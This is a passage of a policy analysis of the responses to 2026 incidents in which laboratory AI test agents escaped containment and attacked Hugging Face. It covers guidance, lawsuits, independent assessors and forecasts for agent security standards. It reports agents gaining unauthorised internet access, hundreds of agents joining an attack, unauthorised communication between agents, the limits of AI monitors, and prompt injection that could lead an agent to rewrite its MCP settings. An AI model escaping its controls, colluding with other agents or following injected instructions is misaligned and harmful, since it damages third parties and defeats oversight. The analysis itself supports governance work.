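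According to Johnson, security experts said that the environments used that summer lacked both such technical controls and outside monitoring. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because researchers have so much data to go through. The agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone.

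In a hypothetical case where 1,200 agents each produce 50 pages of records a day, it would take 200 people, each reading 300 pages a day, to review all 60,000 pages. AI monitors will have to do most of the reading, but they can make the same mistakes as the models they watch, especially if one company built both. A gateway that blocks all unlisted addresses doesn't have to understand what an agent is trying to do, which is a good reason to use one alongside AI monitors.

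The agencies also advise laboratories to try to defeat their own controls before using them, with both people and AI systems. They recommend using AI for these tests only where an agent that strays outside its task could not harm critical systems. The Hugging Face attack began in a security test.

### Reporting and the victims

On reporting, the agencies ask laboratories to work with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. They also ask laboratories to prepare in advance by setting severity criteria and opening a channel for outsiders to report suspected incidents. The practices include no penalty for a laboratory that does none of this, and NSA and its partners only "strongly encourage" adoption.

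A federal reporting duty would help with some cases, but the United States has none in force yet. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the rule implementing the 2022 reporting law was awaiting White House review, and that CISA had meanwhile added more detail about attackers' methods to its existing form. Even when the rule takes effect, a laboratory whose agent caused an incident elsewhere will have a duty under it only if the laboratory counts as an operator of critical infrastructure and suffers an incident itself.

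In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes (2026), a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that the practices neglect victims and leave them dangerously exposed. Suppose a test agent gets into a clinic's computers. The clinic sees a connection from a rented server and can't tell whether it comes from a criminal or a laboratory. To decide whether to warn patients, it has to know what the agent copied and whether the agent is still active. The laboratory's logs are the best record of that. A laboratory that follows the practices would get in touch, but the clinic has no contract with it and can't demand the logs without going to court.

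NIST is aware of part of the problem, since it lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as a subject it still has to work on. The best defence of the practices is that a document for laboratories can't also be a manual for everyone they might harm, and that other guidance addresses defenders. On 30 November CISA warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", tools with which criminals direct AI agents to attack. CISA explained that these tools let attackers work faster and reach more organisations, but do not change their methods or the vulnerabilities they target (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). The FBI publicised a six-step plan for defenders a day later.

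CISA had found agentic AI intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. It urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026). Good access controls would also help the clinic against a stray laboratory agent, because the clinic can block access without knowing who is attempting it. But Parnes is right that these controls would not get the clinic the logs or cover the cost of the damage.

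### Pauses and assessors inside the laboratories

OpenAI reacted faster than any government. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the changes that followed. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also requires a written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next stage of use.

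These measures address the cause more directly than anything a government did, but OpenAI can drop them without anyone's permission, just as it adopted them. An eleven-day pause sets a company back and can benefit rivals that keep training, so a laboratory acting alone has a reason to keep its pauses short.

Agreements with outsiders are a little harder to abandon quietly. On 15 October Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

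Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank can't choose a different one. METR can refuse to endorse a claim, but it can't fine anyone. It can also publish what it finds, which gives it an advantage over a card security assessor, whose report usually goes only to the client.

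Critics quoted by Johnson also object that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research groups instead of established incident response firms. An experienced firm would probably be better at reconstructing how an intruder moved through Hugging Face's network. But METR also had to work out why hundreds of agents had joined the attack, and firms that normally investigate human criminals have little practice at that. The agencies recommend independent external auditors, which could include both research groups and incident response firms.

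### California, Congress and Brussels

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case may depend on what a careful laboratory would have done in July. The October practices can't settle that by themselves, because they didn't exist in July. Older advice could matter more, since security engineers have recommended least privilege for half a century. If the state wins, other laboratories would have a strong reason to treat such advice as obligatory, even without a new law.

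Congress had three major AI proposals before it by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
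| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to answering Parnes. If an agent damaged the clinic's systems, the clinic could seek compensation from the developer. That would move the loss to the party best able to prevent it, as Anderson recommended for cash machines. But the bill is still a draft with a single Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

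The European Commission can act without a new law. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). The EU had set that date in the AI Act of 2024, so it was a coincidence that the powers took effect only weeks after the break-ins. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

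Some lawyers argue that the summer's tests fall under the AI Act's exemption for research and testing done before a model goes on the market, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were a real-world system, but OpenAI could answer that it never intended to test anything there. If that answer succeeds, the Commission's powers would be weakest at the stage when these incidents happened.

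### Responses the incidents caused

| Response | Date | Form | Effect of the July incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Binding rule | None |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | Binding rule | None on the law; probably prompted its use |
| OpenAI's pauses | August to October 2026 | Company's own decision | Probably prompted the first; a later escape prompted the second |
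| METR staff inside Anthropic | October 2026 | Contract | Probably one cause among several |
| Ten practices | October 2026 | Guidance | Prompted the document and much of its content |
| NIST's design tenets for agent identity | October 2026 | Guidance | Probably none |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | November 2026 | Contract | Probably a main cause |
| California's case against OpenAI | November 2026 | Lawsuit | Caused it |
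| CISA's and the FBI's advice on attackers' agents | November and December 2026 | Guidance | Little; it concerns criminals' tools |
| Three proposals in Congress | By December 2026 | Binding rules, if enacted | Probably increased support and shaped the liability provision |
| prEN 18282 | Due late 2026 | Guidance with legal effect | None on the January draft |

The work on agent identity is the clearest case of an existing plan continuing. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October, is the second part of a series on identifying agents and controlling their access. Three of the four people who wrote it, Booth, Fisher and Galluzzo, had already worked on the subject in the February concept paper or the August blog post. NIST's November draft taxonomy of attacks also continued existing work by revising an earlier edition.

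The ten practices are harder to classify, because there is no public draft from before July to compare them with. The May workshop covered attacks and misuse as well as malfunctions, whereas the October document covers only agents that nobody directed. Its advice on unauthorised communication between agents also matches what METR found at OpenAI, and the agencies cite these incidents to explain why ordinary security practice needs additions. The break-ins therefore seem to have changed the content of the practices as well as their timing, as DigiNotar did for public certificate logs. But the agencies could publish within three months partly because NIST had already held the workshop.

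The contracts were only partly a response to the incidents. Outside groups had already tested the laboratories' models for years, and METR's work at Anthropic also covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, a question that would have come up without any break-in. At OpenAI, METR spent six days on site in direct response to the attack, and a longer arrangement with METR and others followed less than three months after its report.

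By early December the incidents had produced no new binding rules. The measures they prompted came from organisations using powers they already had, as TSA, the pipeline regulator, did after the Colonial attack. TSA could turn its old guidelines into an order within about three weeks, but the powers used in 2026 were weaker. NIST, for example, can't order a laboratory to do anything.

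## How fast and in what form agent standards are likely to settle

A forecast for agent standards has to start from how long earlier standards took. The table gives the dates for card security, email authentication, CVE, post-quantum key agreement and DNSSEC.

| Standard | First serious harm | First specification | Common specification | First requirement with a penalty | Use by a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
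| Cards | December 1999 | August 2000 | December 2004 | May 2001 | By September 2007 (large US merchants) |
| Email | By 2003 | 2003 | January 2012 | 2022 | By April 2025 (100,000 most popular domains) |
| CVE | No triggering incident | January 1999 | September 1999 | June 2004 | No full count |
| Post-quantum key agreement | None recorded | 2017 | August 2024 | None yet | Late 2025 (human traffic to Cloudflare) |
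| DNSSEC | April 2018 | January 1997 | 2005 | None for most domains | Not reached |

Compliance with card security standards passed 50% among the largest US merchants between March and September 2007. In March, 35% complied, according to The Green Sheet, a payments magazine. By 30 September, the day before Visa's monthly fines began, nearly two-thirds did, according to Business Travel News' *Merchants Accept Data Rules Card Companies Insist on Payment Security Standards*. Compliance rose by about 30 percentage points in the six months before the fines. The research firm Gartner put the average cost of an assessment and the work to pass it at about $693,000, more than twice a year's fines, so the threatened loss of lower interchange rates probably mattered too.

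The date when email senders first faced a penalty depends on what counts as a penalty. Gmail began to require some authentication in 2022, but it started rejecting bulk senders' non-compliant mail outright only in November 2025, according to DMARCguard's *Google, Yahoo, and Microsoft DMARC Requirements* (2026). The date when most domains had adopted DMARC also varies with the sample. EasyDMARC (2026) found that the share of the 1.8 million most popular domains with a DMARC record passed half only this year, rising from 47.7% to 52.1%.

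These are the intervals in years:

| Standard | First harm to common specification | First to common specification | Common specification to penalty | Common specification to majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 5.0 | 4.4 | Penalty came 3.6 years earlier | 2.8 |
| Email | At least 9 | 9 | 10 | 13.3 |
| CVE | – | 0.7 | 4.8 | Unknown |
| Post-quantum key agreement | Standard came first | 7 | None after 2.3 | 1.2 |
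| DNSSEC | Standard came 13 years earlier | 8 | None after 21 | Not reached after 21 |

CVE went from proposal to public list in eight months, while email took about two decades to get from the first SPF draft to rules that large providers enforced.

### Why an average would mislead

The three known intervals in the last column average 5.8 years, but two are under three years and email's is over 13. Without email, the average is 2.0 years. Both averages omit DNSSEC, the slowest case, because most domains have yet to adopt it. Including email and DNSSEC at its present age, the average is at least 9.6 years, and it will grow each year until most domains adopt DNSSEC. The sample is also biased, because these five standards are remembered for having become important. It leaves out Sender ID, which never became a standard.

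The standards that spread quickly had either an enforcing party or conditions that made one unnecessary. Cards had an enforcing party from the start. CVE didn't need one, because a security vendor gained from the shared names as soon as two of its products used them. Post-quantum key agreement also had no enforcing party, but browser makers and Cloudflare controlled both ends of the connection and could switch it on without breaking anything. Support among browsers and other clients rose from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026, according to Cloudflare (2026). Email had neither an enforcing party nor such conditions for its first two decades, and DNSSEC still has neither for most domains.

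HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's main protocol, offers a cleaner comparison because sites had different incentives to adopt the same standard. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how sites that took payments adopted HTTPS early because card industry rules required it. The IETF had standardised it by 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default. The rest of the web adopted it when Let's Encrypt made certificates free and easy to install, browsers began warning users about insecure sites, and the US government required HTTPS on federal websites.

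A known fix also matters, but we can't tell from these cases how much, because all five standards had one, though email's covered only some kinds of forgery. We therefore can't use them to estimate how long a standard takes when nobody knows how to remove the weakness, as with prompt injection.

### How long committees take

Part of the delay comes before adoption begins, while companies argue over the text. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) measured this delay at the IETF, using 3,521 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was becoming commercial. Drafts that became standards took an average of 774 days, a little over two years, from first submission to final revision.

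Some of that time is ordinary review, and hard technical problems take longer. To separate these from commercial conflict, Simcoe used a control group. The IETF also publishes informational and experimental documents, which go through the same process but carry no endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. These took 595 days. As a measure of commercial interest, Simcoe used the share of addresses on each group's mailing list that belonged to companies, and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio. In simplified form, the model is

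*T* = α*S* + β*D* + τ(*S* × *D*) + other factors.

*T* is the number of days, *S* is 1 for a standard and 0 for a document in the control group, and *D* is the company share in percentage points. β measures how delay changes with company share in the control group, where there is nothing to fight over, and τ measures how much more it changes for standards.

Simcoe estimated that each extra percentage point of company participation delayed standards by 7.8 days relative to a control group of other documents. Participation grew by about 30 points over the 1990s, which implies a relative delay of 234 days, or roughly eight months. Part of that gap arises because the control documents moved faster where more companies took part. An analysis of standards alone found a delay of 4.2 days per point, or about four months in all. Other versions of the control-group comparison gave 5.4 to 12.3 days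 per point, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

At the average pace Simcoe found, a draft on agents first submitted in early 2026 would become an IETF standard around spring 2028. That estimate is optimistic because the average excludes drafts that expired. The effect Simcoe found was strongest in the applications and transport groups, whose work is close to the products that companies sell. Agent protocols also belong there, and nearly every company that helps write them sells agents or services that agents use.

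A smaller governing group might set standards faster. Bucknall and colleagues compare the IETF with the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP. A committee of ten randomly chosen participants appoints much of the IETF's leadership. The foundation reserves nearly all its board seats for eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. MCP has two lead maintainers with lifetime appointments. Bucknall and colleagues worry that outsiders can't hold this group to account, and that it could refuse security measures that don't suit its members. They also acknowledge that concentrated control might help security, because a few people can prioritize it. MCP's login rules went through four revisions in 17 months, less time than the average IETF standard took to be published, which supports that possibility.

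### Security added after adoption

*From TCP/IP to MCP* concludes that when a protocol neglects security early, the resulting flaws become harder to fix as the protocol spreads. The early internet connected academics who trusted each other, and engineers have been adding protection ever since. IPv6, which replaces the internet's addressing system, dates from 1998 but serves only about half of users today. MCP has much less time to correct its mistakes. It had over 70,000 potential servers about 15 months after its release, while the internet took roughly two decades to connect a comparable number of computers.

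Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a problem that OX Security disclosed in April 2026. MCP's official development kits start a local server by passing a command from the settings file to the operating system, so an attacker who can change the file can run any program. One proposed fix was to launch only servers with a verified description, but this would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Anthropic replied that MCP treats the settings as trusted, so application developers are responsible for protecting them. That answer is reasonable when only the user can edit the file, but weaker when an agent can edit it too, because instructions on a web page the agent reads could lead it to change the file.

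Bucknall and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of securing the internet is a "lower bound" on the difficulty of securing agents, which is more pessimistic than the estimates below. Their argument is good for prompt injection, where many remedies don't exist yet. For login, the comparison seems too pessimistic, because HTTPS needed action from millions of website owners, while a handful of companies make the most popular agents and could refuse to connect to insecure servers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the official kits could warn users about unverified servers, as browsers did with unencrypted sites. They say they have not measured whether MCP already has a security deficit.

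### Estimates for four layers of agent security

Standards for the different layers of agent security will probably settle at different times. The estimates that follow are the author's own, and each is for a settled standard.

**The naming and reporting of failures** most resembles CVE. Ordinary flaws in agent software already receive CVE numbers, and agencies have begun to define incidents that no attacker caused. CVE is a poor precedent for flaws in a model's behaviour, because its entries describe them poorly and developers gain little by publicising them. A law can give developers a reason to report these flaws. The EU's fines for manufacturers that don't report exploited flaws begin in December 2027, so a common format for agent incidents could be both compulsory and widely used in about 2028 at the earliest. The estimate allows developers of leading agents until the end of 2030 to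 follow such a format.

**Identity and delegated permission** most resembles email authentication, because both sides of a connection have to change and a standard can be in place without protecting anyone. But a few agent makers could enforce this one. If the basic login rules become stable in 2027, majority use would come in late 2029 if adoption takes as long as it did for cards, or in 2040 if it takes as long as it did for email. The estimate here is closer to the card date, with most public servers that hold private data passing basic checks by the end of 2031. It doesn't cover passing authority between companies, which will probably take longer.

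Card payments need a separate estimate within this layer because Visa and Mastercard already have contracts with banks and shops and vet the agents that join their schemes. In 2001 Visa punished merchants before the networks had a common standard, and this could happen again. The estimate covers the period to the end of 2029 and excludes purchases by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

**Audited operating controls**, such as limits on access, logs and incident plans, have PCI DSS as their precedent. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, compare four candidates:

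| Candidate | First issued | Certificate | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | 2023 | Yes | General management rules for all kinds of AI |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 2023 | No | Voluntary advice with suggested controls |
| STAR for AI | 2025 | Yes | Detailed controls, mainly for cybersecurity |
| AIUC-1 | 2025 | Yes | Detailed controls for agents, with quarterly tests |

Agent standards now resemble card security in 2001, when each card network had its own programme. The networks took 4.4 years to get from Visa's first rules to a common standard, and the same interval starting in 2025 would end in 2029. But card rules protect one kind of data, whereas an agent may handle anything from refunds to medical records, and auditors have to recheck it whenever its model changes. Because of these differences, the estimate for a common agent standard extends to the end of 2032.

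**Resistance to prompt injection** has no good precedent. The nearest is NIST's encryption contest, which took almost eight years even though it started with designs that nobody had yet broken. By contrast, attackers can already hijack even the most robust AI models. A standard could still require agents to reach a minimum score against attacks that testers keep updating. The estimate is for a rule of this kind by the end of 2034. A specification that fully eliminates the flaw by then is much less likely, at perhaps 5%.

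The next table breaks the chance of a settled standard into three steps. Each percentage is the chance that a step happens by the end of the period, given that the steps to its left also do. Multiplying the percentages gives the overall chance, rounded to the nearest 5%. The steps can happen in any order.

| Layer (author's estimates) | Most likely period | Common version exists | An enforcing party requires it | Most of those covered follow | Settled by the end of the period |
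|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming and reporting | 2028–2030 | 85% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Identity and permission, card payments | 2027–2029 | 90% | 95% | 80% | 70% |
| Identity and permission, elsewhere | 2028–2031 | 90% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Audited operating controls | 2029–2032 | 80% | 75% | 65% | 40% |
| Resistance to prompt injection | 2031–2034 | 60% | 60% | 55% | 20% |

Each percentage is a judgement, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and multiply again. For identity outside card payments, someone who accepts the "lower bound" argument might halve the percentages for the last two steps, which would reduce the result from 50% to about 13%.

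AI could speed up adoption enough to make every estimate in the table too slow. If coding agents can update a company's servers overnight, they will reduce the work that kept domain owners from adopting DMARC properly. But the same progress helps attackers, and a common version of a standard may go out of date before most companies have adopted it. One of the weakest assumptions behind the estimates is that these effects roughly cancel out for login and controls.

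### Contracts and procurement

The first binding rules will probably come through contracts. Card networks can refuse agents, cloud companies can remove unsafe services from their marketplaces, and model makers can cut off customers. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a condition in those providers' terms of use would reach most businesses quickly. But these companies would be writing rules for their own customers. The card networks pushed much of the work onto merchants, and Anthropic, in its answer to OX Security, also left the work to others. Contracts are therefore likely to settle login and payments before they settle what model makers owe the people who use their products.

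Government purchasing can move almost as fast. Federal agencies adopted DMARC quickly once the government ordered them to, and the first penalty for ignoring CVE was a lost military sale. A purchasing requirement affects a company's other customers only if the company sells them the same product, but software makers usually prefer to maintain one version. The first requirement for audited controls seems most likely to come from government purchasing, because a department can name an existing certificate in a tender without waiting for the four candidates to merge.

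### Insurers as enforcing parties

Insurers pay for harm, so they have reason to demand precautions from customers. Trout and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories, which American property insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire risk. In practice, its certificate became a requirement for insurance and sales, and building codes later referred to it. In 1996 the organisation issued a standard for switches that cut the power when faulty wiring sparks, and the national model code required them in 1999. American home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other improvements in housing probably contributed.

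Insurance against hacking is a less encouraging precedent. Insurers now commonly expect multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login, such as a code from a phone. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread it much earlier, before ransomware drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. When insurers compete hard for customers, those with strict conditions lose business to those without them. So insurers tended to tighten their conditions only after large losses, as the card networks did with chips in the United States.

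Most insurers don't yet enforce security standards for agents. As of March 2026, over 90% of their exposure to agent risk was in policies that don't mention AI. Some have started to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, using forms available since January. An exclusion protects the insurer without specifying what the customer must improve. Policies that explicitly cover AI can require improvements, but their limits currently reach only about $50 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concludes that limits could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share incident data, agree on policy wording and support common standards.

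An insurer's power to make businesses certify their agents often depends on whether someone else requires those businesses to be insured. Suppose a travel company pays $40,000 a year to insure its booking agent, and a security certificate costs $25,000 a year. A 10% discount for certified agents would save the company only $4,000, so it won't buy the certificate. But if insurers refuse to cover uncertified agents, and hotels refuse to deal with uninsured travel companies, the company needs the certificate to stay in business.

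Trout and colleagues expect insurers to lead, giving them a larger and earlier role than this forecast does. The 40% estimate for audited controls is based on government buyers and large customers going first, with insurers strengthening a requirement already in place. The lead author and two others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains AIUC-1 and would gain if insurers required it. The paper discloses this and lists AIUC-1's drawbacks, including its cost to companies and its frequent changes. Its case for quarterly tests is still sound, because a yearly certificate would provide little evidence about a model that its developer replaces every few months.

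### Legislation and the duty of care

Legislation is most likely to settle the rules for reporting, where commercial incentives are weakest. It is poorly suited to detailed technical rules, because these become outdated quickly and laws are often delayed, as the EU's duties for high-risk systems have been.

Courts may supply a general duty sooner than legislatures. In American negligence cases, judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented, a test known as the Hand formula. A company was careless if

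*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it would have reduced the probability of the harm, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a laboratory could have cut off a test agent's internet access for $20,000, and this would have lowered the chance of a $10 million loss from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is $100,000, so a court could find the laboratory negligent for not doing it.

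A published standard helps a court decide which precautions a careful company would have considered. Trout and colleagues expect American judges to look to NIST's framework more than to ISO 42001, as they have with cybersecurity, and warn that a certificate will almost never decide a case alone. California's suit against OpenAI could become the first important test. A judgment would also affect the other routes, because insurers and large customers would write its reasoning into their contracts. But many such cases end in a settlement, which would leave other companies unsure what the law requires.

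### Events that would change the estimates

Some events should change these estimates substantially, although no single outcome can prove a 50% estimate wrong. The events in the last column would show that the reasoning behind the estimates was mistaken.

| Layer | Would speed it up | Would slow it down | Would refute the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming and reporting | An EU fine in 2028 for an unreported agent incident | The EU and the US adopt incompatible definitions of an incident | By the end of 2029, outside investigators still find most serious incidents before developers report them |
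| Card payments | Visa or Mastercard makes shops liable for agent orders without a valid mandate | Agents come to pay mostly by bank transfer or cryptocurrency | No network has penalised anyone under its agent rules by the end of 2028 |
| Identity elsewhere | A leading agent refuses to connect to servers that fail basic login checks | New revisions keep breaking older products | A survey in 2029 finds flaws in nearly all servers, as in 2026, and no large agent maker turns them away |
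| Audited controls | A large government buyer requires one of the four candidates | Insurers compete by dropping their conditions | Buyers still accept several incompatible certificates in 2031 |
| Prompt injection | A design withstands several generations of automated attackers | Each new attacker defeats the previous year's best defence | A proven separation of instructions from data reaches ordinary products by 2029, which would make 20% far too low |

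A large theft through agents would change some rows more than others, depending on how it was done. If criminals stole money with copied agent tokens, card networks and agent makers could act within weeks, because they already have draft standards and the power to impose them. The estimate for identity outside card payments might then rise from 50% to 70%. If the thieves used prompt injection instead, companies would probably restrict what agents may do and buyers would demand audits, so the estimate for operating controls would rise. The estimate for prompt injection itself should barely move, since a theft would increase demand for a remedy without providing one.
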